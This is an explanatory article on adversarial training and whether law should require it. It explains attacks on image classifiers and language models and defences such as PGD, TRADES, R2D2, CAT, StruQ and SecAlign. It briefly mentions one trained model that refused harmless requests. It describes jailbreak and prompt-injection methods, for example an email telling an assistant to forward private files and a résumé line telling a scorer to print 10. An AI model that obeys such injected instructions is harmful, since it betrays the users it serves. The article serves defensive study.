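# Adversarial training as a security requirement for AI systems

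## Attacks on machine-learning systems and the forms a requirement can take

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway, hoping it will withstand similar attacks once it is in use.

Researchers at Google made adversarial training practical for image classifiers in 2014, and developers have since applied it to other systems, including the language models behind chatbots. Machine-learning models now sort email, detect malicious software and read road signs, and some people have reasons to make them fail. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to leave the defence of these systems to their developers or to set requirements, and what any requirements should be.

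### Models, parameters and loss

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In a spam filter, the function takes in an email as a set of numbers, combines those numbers with the parameters, and outputs a verdict of spam or not spam. A training program sets the parameters by running the model on thousands of emails that people have labelled, measuring how wrong each verdict is, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

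The loss function measures the model's error. Researchers often write it as J(θ, x, y), where θ is the model's parameters, x is the input and y is the correct answer. Training changes θ to reduce J. An attacker who wants the trained model to fail can instead leave θ alone and change x to increase J.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials. It uses "model" to mean only the parameters, and "AI system" to mean the model plus the sensors, hardware, software and fixed rules around it. A developer can often make a system safer without changing the model, for example by limiting what the system may do with the model's output.

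They also explain why flaws in models differ from ordinary software bugs. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines and patch them. A model's weakness arises from how its training data and algorithm interact, so fixing it may require expensive retraining, and the retrained model may do worse on ordinary inputs. Sometimes no fix is feasible, and the owner has to either switch the system off or run it with a known weakness.

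### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the most complete public catalogue of attacks and sets out a common vocabulary.

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a model that has already been trained. An altered input is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly and a second picture that looks identical to a human eye but gets the wrong label. The change can also be visible. In one experiment in the NIST catalogue, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a classifier misread signs that any driver would have understood.

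It can be hard to tell evasion from ordinary behaviour. Musser and colleagues point out that someone wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may or may not be attacking it. Real attackers also tend to use less sophisticated methods than researchers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites built to steal passwords) that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Investigators found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using mathematical optimisation.

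A poisoning attack corrupts the data or components from which a model is trained. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages for the spam filter SpamBayes could make it useless. The attacker sends spam containing many words from legitimate mail. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks messages its users want.

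A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. In BadNets, a 2017 experiment, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Tests on ordinary images are unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because those images do not contain the patch.

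Privacy attacks extract information about the training data. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease, an attacker who establishes that a person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis. In model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or build a substitute that performs about as well. The copy may have commercial value, and the thief can also use it to practise other attacks.

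The last two families concern language models. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Asking the model to play a character who has no restrictions is a well-known example. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. Suppose an assistant summarises a person's inbox, and one of the emails contains a line telling the assistant to forward private files to a stranger. The assistant may obey, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel and has no reliable way to keep them apart. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, and use "direct" for attacks that the user types in.)

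### What the attacker knows

A model can be robust only against an attacker with certain abilities, and a statement of those abilities is called a threat model. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) build their threat model from the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and capability to change the data. For images, researchers often express capability as a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change to an input that they assume the attacker can make.

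Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with full ("white-box") access has the model's parameters, training data and design, and can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. One with partial ("gray-box") access might know the design but not the parameters. One with only query ("black-box") access can just send inputs and see the answers, but that is often enough. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting inputs on the real target, where many of them also work.

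A requirement that assumed attackers could only query a model would be easier to meet than one that assumed full access, but it would miss part of the danger. Fatima, in *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers, considers query-only attacks more relevant because outsiders rarely get complete access to a commercial model. That is true of many companies' products, but some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks developed on those open models can carry over to closed ones. They give as a second reason for testing with full access that it measures the worst case.

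An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence and keeps adjusting it until it works. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that stopped the standard attacks, and others have soon broken them with adaptive ones. One team, cited in the NIST catalogue, got past 13 defences this way. Passing a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence of security.

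### From spam filters to adversarial training

Biggio and Roli complain that newcomers date the study of such attacks to 2014, a decade after it began. They trace it to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), a paper on spam. Spammers had learned to beat filters by inserting harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and engineers were rebuilding the filters by hand after every new trick. Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest as a game. Each change to an email makes it less useful to the spammer, since a message that is too heavily disguised no longer sells the product. Their program calculated the least damaging disguise that would get past an ordinary filter, then built a new filter to catch messages disguised that way. In their experiments, the new filter could do far better than one trained in the standard way.

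The calculation assumed that each side knew everything relevant about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and instead studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it.

Research on these attacks turned to neural networks with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a label of their choosing. Barely visible changes made a leading image classifier label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Random noise was much less harmful. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, whereas much smaller changes found by the search reduced its accuracy to zero. A fair share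 of these examples also fooled other networks, even ones trained on different data.

Szegedy and colleagues then added adversarial examples to the training set. A small network trained this way had an error rate below 1.2% on ordinary digits, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard technique. The result concerned accuracy on ordinary inputs, not resistance to attack, and finding each adversarial example took too long for the method to be widely used.

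*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster search. The method needs one calculation per image and shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. This speed made it practical to include fresh attacks at every step of training. In a test on handwritten digits, each pixel could shift by a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read. Adversarial training reduced the share of attacked digits that the network misread from 89.4% to 17.9%, and slightly lowered the error on unaltered digits.

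The improvement was large, but the test used the same kind of attack as the training, so it did not measure how well the network would resist other kinds. When the trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

### Two things with similar names

Adversarial testing means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. When the testers have the owner's permission, people usually call it red-teaming. The testing itself does not change the model. A developer may use the findings to retrain the model, but may also add a filter, restrict access or do nothing, so a law that requires adversarial testing does not require adversarial training.

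A generative adversarial network is a pair of neural networks that a developer trains against each other so that one learns to produce realistic new data, such as pictures of faces. It shares only the word "adversarial" with adversarial training, since its purpose is to generate data and there is no outside attacker to defend against.

### Four forms of policy

A government that wants models to resist attack can write its rule in several ways. The example rules below are invented, and all concern a model that recognises road signs for a car.

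A technique mandate specifies the method that the developer must use: "A manufacturer shall train the model on adversarial examples before selling any vehicle that relies on it." Such a rule is short, and compliance looks easy to establish. But adversarial training varies in strength. Vassilev and colleagues observe that training against stronger attacks makes a model more resilient, so a manufacturer could comply by training against one weak attack and gain very little resilience. A careful drafter would also have to specify the attacks and revise the list as new ones appeared.

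A performance standard specifies a result but not the method for reaching it: "The model shall identify at least 80 percent of test signs correctly when an attacker with full access may change each pixel by up to 3 percent of its range." The 80 percent is the required robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right without an attack. The 3 percent limit matters a great deal. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring accuracy over a range of attack strengths, because the model that does best on clean data can fall behind as the attacks get stronger. The example standard also doesn't cover stickers, which alter a few pixels by far more than 3 percent.

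Under a process requirement, the developer must assess a risk, decide on measures and document the decision. Such a requirement might read: "A manufacturer shall assess how attackers could mislead the model, adopt measures in proportion to the risk, and keep a record of its reasons." The manufacturer might choose adversarial training as one of the measures, or omit it if there were good grounds for relying on something else, such as a map the car uses to locate signs.

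Voluntary guidance recommends a measure without requiring it, as in "Manufacturers should consider adversarial training for models that recognise road signs." One example is the NIST catalogue, in which Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training among the most promising defences against evasion and explain in a footnote that the document creates no legal requirement.

The road-sign model is a fairly easy case because a drafter can write down a limit on pixel changes. Nobody has an equally natural measure for how far an attacker may reword a request to a chatbot, or for what a stranger may put in an email that an AI assistant will read. A form of rule that works for one kind of system may be unworkable for another, so which of the four forms, if any, fits adversarial training may depend on the system.

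## How adversarial training works

Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that a developer could attack a network at every step of its training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave this procedure a precise mathematical goal. Researchers still use that formula for image classifiers and have adapted it for language models.

### The min-max objective

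Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the training examples. Mądry and colleagues look for parameters that give a low average loss after an attacker has altered every example in the most damaging way allowed:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the model's parameters, which the developer chooses.
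- x is an input, such as a picture stored as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label.
- δ (delta) is the attacker's change to the input. It has one number for each pixel, and the attacker adds it to x.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. In the main experiments, ‖δ‖ means the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than ε.
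- L is the loss, the same quantity as J in the notation of Goodfellow and colleagues.

The attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets by finding the permitted change, δ, that makes the model most wrong. The developer solves the minimum outside the brackets by finding parameters for which even that change does little harm. If the loss stays low at the worst permitted δ, no permitted change fools the model on those examples. This guarantee does not cover changes outside the budget.

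The budget must also be small enough that the altered picture still shows the same thing, because the label y stays the same however the attacker alters x. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half of the range from black to white can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

### The one-step and many-step attacks

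The maximum is too hard to calculate exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it with a search. The search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if any one pixel became slightly brighter. Calculating the gradient requires full access to the model, which developers have during training.

The fast search that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step:

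1. Run the model on x and calculate the loss.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each number, plus or minus.
4. Move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its sign. The result is x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), where ∇ₓL is the gradient.

This works well if the loss keeps rising in a straight line from x to the edge of the budget. In a neural network the loss often curves, and the single step can miss the worst input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and checks the direction again after each one:

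1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and use the final picture.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

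It was not obvious that PGD would come close to the true maximum loss. To check, Madry et al. ran it on several pictures from 100,000 random starting points each. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but the losses were all similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The experiment is good evidence about such attackers but not a proof, and they acknowledge that isolated inputs with a much higher loss may exist.

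The strength of the search affects the measured result as well as the training. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. With the same budget of 8, it got 56.1% right under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A performance standard that specified a budget but not an attack would therefore let a manufacturer report the highest of the three attack results.

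### The training loop

Training alternates between attacking the model and correcting it:

1. Take a small batch of training examples with their correct labels.
2. Attack each example with PGD, using the model's current parameters.
3. Run the model on the altered examples and calculate the loss against the original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces this loss.
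5. Take the next batch and attack again from scratch, since the parameters have changed and the old attacks may no longer be the worst ones.

Step 4 holds the altered pictures fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut when the function is smooth and the search finds the exact maximum, but neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

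Goodfellow and colleagues used a milder objective that weighted the losses on the clean and attacked examples equally. They also tested whether the search was necessary by training networks on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack. Those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, compared with 17.9% for the adversarially trained network. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely produce hard training examples.

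Training with a weak search can leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks using FGSM with a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. A test with FGSM would not reveal this problem.

Network size also affects whether adversarial training works, because a boundary that keeps a margin around every training example has to be more complicated than one that only separates the examples. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every picture to the same class, although they could learn the ordinary task easily.

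### A worked example

A classifier with two inputs is small enough to attack and retrain by hand. Suppose its weights are w = (2, −1). It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. It uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y × score)), where y is the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the score has the correct sign and is far from zero, and it grows as the score moves toward the wrong sign.

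The input is (1, 0.5) and the correct label is +1. The score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the classifier is right, and the loss is 0.20.

An attacker may now change each input by up to 0.6. The attacker lowers the first input, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative weight, because both changes lower the score. The altered input is (0.4, 1.1), with a score of 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3. The classifier now outputs −1, and the loss rises to 0.85. For a linear model like this one, FGSM finds the worst input exactly, because the score changes at a constant rate as each input changes.

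The developer takes one training step of size 1 on the altered input, keeping the label +1. For the logistic loss, this step multiplies the altered input by the probability that the model assigned to the wrong answer, here about 0.57, and adds the result to the weights. The new weights are (2 + 0.57 × 0.4, −1 + 0.57 × 1.1), or about (2.23, −0.37).

With these weights the clean score is about 2.05. The attacker's best input is still (0.4, 1.1), but its score is now about 0.49, so the attack fails.

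The most that an attacker can take off the score is ε multiplied by the sum of the weights' sizes. That was 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 before the step and is about 0.6 × 2.6 = 1.56 after it. Most of the correction went to the second weight, because each weight changes in proportion to its own altered input, and 1.1 is larger than 0.4. One ordinary training step on the clean input would have given weights of about (2.18, −0.91) and a worst-case score of −0.13, and the attack would still have worked. (Further ordinary steps would eventually defeat it too, but only because there is a single example to fit. A real classifier has to fit thousands, which pull the weights in different directions.)

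Images are easy to attack because they have thousands of pixels, and changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the model's score. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that if a linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, an attacker who can change each input by up to ε can move the score by ε × m × n. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean digits, but 99% when each pixel could shift by a quarter of its range.

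### TRADES and the choice between clean and robust accuracy

The min-max objective counts only the loss under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wanted to control how much clean accuracy to give up. They first split the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get the model to mislabel, into two parts. One part comes from inputs that the model mislabels without any attack. The other comes from inputs that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of the boundary between two labels, where a permitted change can push them across.

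Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

minimise over θ: the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × the maximum over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output for the clean input and f(x′) is its output for the altered one. The first term is the loss used in ordinary training. The second penalises the model when its answer changes under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. The second term doesn't use the label y, so a developer can also calculate it on unlabelled pictures.

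The developer adds a tiny amount of random noise to x and then takes PGD steps towards the input whose output differs most from f(x). The noise is necessary because at x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. The developer then adjusts the parameters to reduce both terms together.

The number 1/λ (λ is the Greek letter lambda) sets the weight of the second term. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ten different values, including these:

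| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increase in the table lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 18. The next lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On handwritten digits, an easier task, robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7% over the full range, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

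Zhang and colleagues also built an artificial case in which the conflict is unavoidable. A line is divided into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can always push a point into the neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, whether or not it is attacked. The right trade-off depends on how often attacks will happen and how much damage each kind of error does, and those facts concern the product and its users more than the model.

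### What changes for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace a token with a different one, so an attack on text cannot simply follow the gradient in small steps. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁹⁰ different endings of 20 tokens.

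A deeper problem is that the perturbation budget is hard to define for text. A small change to each pixel leaves a stop sign looking like a stop sign, but adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewrite can leave its meaning intact. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), sorts known attacks into seven types. Some attacks append meaningless strings found by calculation, while others reorder or space out the text, use persuasion, or lead the model on over several turns of conversation. No single measure of distance covers all of these, so there is no natural ε to put in the formula.

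A classifier's correct answer is one of a short list of labels, but a language model can produce any text. The developer therefore has to supply examples of the response the model should give and often of the one it should avoid.

Xu and colleagues distinguish defenders who have a model's parameters from those who see only its inputs and outputs. The second group can filter text but cannot retrain the model. Adversarial training is therefore possible for the company that develops a model, or for someone who has downloaded an open one. A business that only sends requests to another company's model cannot do adversarial training, and so could not comply with a law requiring it.

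Developers have adapted adversarial training to language models in three main ways. All three are forms of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples.

### Training on attack prompts found by search

The most direct adaptation is to search for actual text that breaks the model and train on it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a set of standard tests for jailbreaks, did this with a method called R2D2. R2D2 uses an existing attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG starts from a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens in the prompt, using gradients to estimate which swaps will make the model more likely to begin a compliant answer.

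GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with seven billion parameters, far too long to start afresh at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of attacks and improves them gradually:

1. Set up a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the opening of the harmful answer it aims for.
2. At each training step, pick eight of them and advance each by five steps of GCG against the current model.
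3. Calculate an "away" loss, which is high when the model is likely to give the harmful opening, and a "toward" loss, which is high when it is unlikely to give a fixed refusal.
4. Add the loss on a batch of ordinary conversations, so that the model stays useful.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the total.
6. After every 50 adjustments, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model of the same size. Protection also improved against every other attack in the comparison, but by less against attacks unlike GCG, such as persuasive prompts written by a second language model. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training on several kinds of attack at once. Training attacks can also come from self-play, a method OpenAI has used in which an attacking model and a defending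 model train against each other.

The assumed attacker is a user with full access to the model who alters the prompt in ways that GCG can find. Some evidence suggests that the protection extends beyond the exact attacks used in training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study by Fu and colleagues found that training on hostile suffixes of one length also protects against much longer ones, up to roughly the square of that length. This finding covers only suffixes, so a developer can't infer from it how the model will respond when someone rephrases the request.

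A model can also learn from its training examples to refuse requests because of their wording rather than their content. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb if the user asked politely. The model had apparently learned to refuse blunt commands, because most of the harmful requests in its training set were worded that way.

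### Training against changes to internal representations

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the slow search through text. Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so a developer can give them a budget and attack them with gradient steps, much as with pixels. The method is called continuous adversarial training, or CAT:

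1. Take a harmful request and convert its tokens to embeddings.
2. Search for a change to each embedding, no larger than ε, that makes a chosen harmful answer as likely as possible. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten gradient steps.
3. Adjust the parameters so that, with those changes in place, a safe answer becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well.

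This attack is targeted, meaning it aims to produce one particular bad answer, whereas the attack in image training aims only to raise the loss on the correct label. Xhonneux and colleagues also built a variant, CAPO, which penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour and needs no ordinary conversations in the training set.

They set ε between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of an embedding. ε again limits how large a change the attack can make, but it is now a distance inside one particular model. An altered embedding usually corresponds to no token, so nobody could type it into a chatbot. The method is useful only if resistance to these attacks carries over to attacks made of real text.

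"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" reports that training against perturbed embeddings largely protected models from text attacks too, with about 299 times less computation than R2D2. One attack that uses a second model to write prompts succeeded 40% of the time against the R2D2 model and 10% of the time against a CAT model of the same family. CAPO fine-tuning without the attack step did not improve robustness, so the improvement came from training against the attacks. The tests used only 40 harmful requests and models of at most seven billion parameters, and the prompt-writing attack still succeeded often against two of the five models trained with CAT.

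In latent adversarial training, the attack alters a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of or in addition to the embeddings. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that fine-tuning often suppresses a harmful capability without removing it. Later layers represent more abstract features of the text, so an attack there may reactivate the capability directly, and training can then work against it.

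Their procedure for jailbreaks starts from triples of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal:

1. Run the model on the request and alter the activations at four layers spread through the network, with a separate budget for each.
2. Choose the changes that push the model towards the harmful answer and away from the refusal.
3. Adjust the parameters so that the model refuses despite the changes.
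4. Use ordinary conversations to keep its other behaviour close to the original.

Sheshadri and colleagues applied this together with embedding attacks to Meta's Llama 3 8B. The success rate of GCG fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of an attack that writes the first words of the model's answer fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. Ordinary refusal training, which doesn't attack the model's internals, lowered the rates to 3.9% and 13.5%, so much of the gain came from the simpler method. They still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand.

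In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tried adversarial training on image networks with attacks that changed the networks' internal activations. In some networks, the activations grew so large during training that a change of fixed size no longer mattered. Training with attacks on the input usually gave better results.

Neither experiment explains why training on impossible inputs should protect against possible ones. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the first theoretical account. They study a simplified language model whose prompt consists of N solved examples of a numerical problem followed by one unsolved case. During training, an attacker alters the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. In the test, the attacker alters the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ (rho). That corresponds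 to a real attacker who can change the text but not the embeddings. They prove that the error under this attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴), plus a constant.

The σ (sigma) values measure how strongly the model's embedding step stretches its input in each of d directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. Because ε is in the denominator, training with a larger budget ε lowers this upper bound on the error if the σ values stay the same.

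The result helps explain the transfer from embeddings to text, but it does not guarantee that transfer in a chatbot. The simplified model has a single linear layer and solves regression problems, and Fu and Wang analyse a substitute for the real training objective. A lower upper bound on the error also does not prove that the error itself is lower. Fu and Wang argue that the simplified setting resembles a real language model closely enough to be informative.

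ER-CAT, a new version of CAT based on the theory, discourages the σ values from spreading too far apart. On Vicuna, an open model, it preserved much more of the original usefulness than CAT did. A judge preferred Vicuna's answers to a reference model's 65% of the time after ER-CAT, compared with 37% after CAT and 77% before either kind of training. GCG attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time after ER-CAT and 12.6% after CAT. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT left the model less useful than CAT did and defended better against only two of the six attacks.

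These results support the theory only weakly. Fu and Wang gave the safety part of the objective a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and that difference alone could explain why Vicuna stayed more useful. Changing the strength of the new term also had little effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to the program that adjusts the parameters.

All of these methods assume an attacker who can alter the model's internal numbers within a budget, as a stand-in for a user who can alter only text. If the model is open, anyone who has downloaded the parameters can change the embeddings directly, without staying within that budget. Developers can also combine approaches, as in MixAT, a method from Dékány and colleagues that trains on both altered embeddings and real attack prompts.

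### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to protect it against prompt injection, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that uses a model to score job applications from 1 to 10. An applicant hides a line in a résumé telling the model to print 10. Printing 10 is not offensive, but it defeats the purpose of the program.

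They compare this to an old weakness in the telephone network. Telephone exchanges once sent their control signals over the same line as callers' voices, and people made free calls by playing the right tone into the handset. The phone companies fixed this by giving control signals a separate channel. StruQ attempts the same separation for a language model by placing a program in front of a specially trained model.

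The program takes the developer's instruction and the outside data separately and joins them with reserved markers. It deletes any copy of those markers from the data, so an attacker cannot forge the start of a new instruction. The training then teaches the model which part to obey:

1. Take a standard training set in which each example has an instruction, some data and a good answer.
2. Leave half of the examples unchanged, so that the model keeps its general ability.
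3. In a quarter of them, add an instruction from another example to the end of the data.
4. In the remaining quarter, add a fake answer followed by another instruction, with imitation markers, so that the original task appears to be finished.
5. Train the model to give the answer to the original instruction every time.

Chen and colleagues point out that StruQ, unlike the min-max method, does not search for the worst-case attack. Its training attacks combine existing examples, which takes little compute, and they do not adapt as the model improves. In tests on two open models, hand-written injections succeeded at most 2% of the time, compared with up to 96% before. Attacks that GCG had optimised for each case still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other. The usefulness of the answers barely changed.

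The separation is also weaker than the one in a telephone exchange. The program can guarantee that the markers are genuine, but whether the model follows them depends on its training.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traced part of StruQ's weakness to its loss function. StruQ minimises −log p(y_w | x), where p(y_w | x) is the probability the model gives to y_w, the answer to the genuine instruction, when the input x contains an injection. In a classifier with a few labels, making the right one more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. A language model has so many possible answers that training can raise the probability of y_w without much lowering that of y_l, the answer to the injected instruction.

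SecAlign therefore trains on both answers:

1. Take an ordinary instruction with its data, and add another instruction to the data.
2. Record the answer to the genuine instruction as desirable and the answer to the injected one as undesirable.
3. Adjust the parameters to widen the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, compared with the gap in the original model.

Step 3 uses direct preference optimisation, a standard technique for teaching language models which of two answers people prefer. No human has to judge the answers, because the position of each instruction determines which answer is right. *SecAlign* reports that hand-written injections never succeeded in its tests, and that optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, under a quarter of the rate against StruQ. Training used only simple injections, so some of the protection carried over to attacks the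 model had not seen. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which attacked both defences with methods designed around the models' internal structure, also identifies the change in training as the main difference between the two.

Both methods assume that the attacker can write anything in the data and knows the developer's instruction and the format, but cannot change either. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker use the model's parameters to prepare the injection, which they think most real attackers could not do. OpenAI has extended the same principle to several ranks of message and has used it in GPT-4o mini. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, which rank above anything the model reads from a tool.

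This kind of threat model limits where the attacker can write and needs no ε. That makes it easier to state in a rule than a limit on rewording, at least for a program with one fixed instruction and a separate block of data. It is harder to apply to an assistant whose user says "do what my manager asks in this email", because the model has to follow some instructions in the data and ignore others, and it can't tell which to follow from their position.

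## The case for requiring it by law

In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in 2019, Marcus Comiter set out a detailed plan for compulsory protection against attacks on AI. He proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes modelled on PCI, the security rules for businesses that handle card payments.

The proposal would make compliance compulsory for government uses of AI, for companies that sell AI to the government, and for private uses where an attack could do severe harm to society or public safety, such as content filters and self-driving vehicles. Compliance would be optional for everything else, to avoid slowing innovation. Existing bodies would run the programmes. The US Justice Department, for example, could make compliance a condition of its grants to police forces.

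The plan lists six practices:

- Before building a system, decide whether AI suits the job at all. This means weighing the system's value, how easy it would be to attack, the damage an attack would do, the cost of going without it, and the alternatives.
- Check how training data is collected, and restrict who may share it.
- Protect datasets and models against theft and tampering.
- Get better at detecting intruders, and users who seem to be preparing an attack.
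- Write plans for responding to the likeliest attacks.
- Keep a map of which systems share data or models, so that the operator knows at once what else a breach has exposed.

Adversarial training is not on Comiter's list, and he never uses the term. He believed that attacks exploit limits in the algorithms that nobody could yet fix, so most of the practices protect what surrounds the model. He mentions more robust algorithms only in a separate recommendation on research funding.

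### Does anyone ask for adversarial training by name?

Proposals for a law that names adversarial training are hard to find. Most proposals call for evidence that a system is secure. In *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023), MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, proposes requiring an "assurance case" before a system is deployed. This is a documented argument that the system has certain critical properties. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026), a survey of attacks that alter a single pixel, calls for compulsory robustness testing in healthcare, vehicles and critical infrastructure. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) suggests that purchasing rules and certification could set minimum levels of robustness.

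Other proposals extend general duties to AI. Dempsey (2021) argues in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* that policies on reporting software flaws should explicitly cover AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, deals with published safety plans and outside audits, and its synopsis mentions no training method. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" and leaves the choice of measure open.

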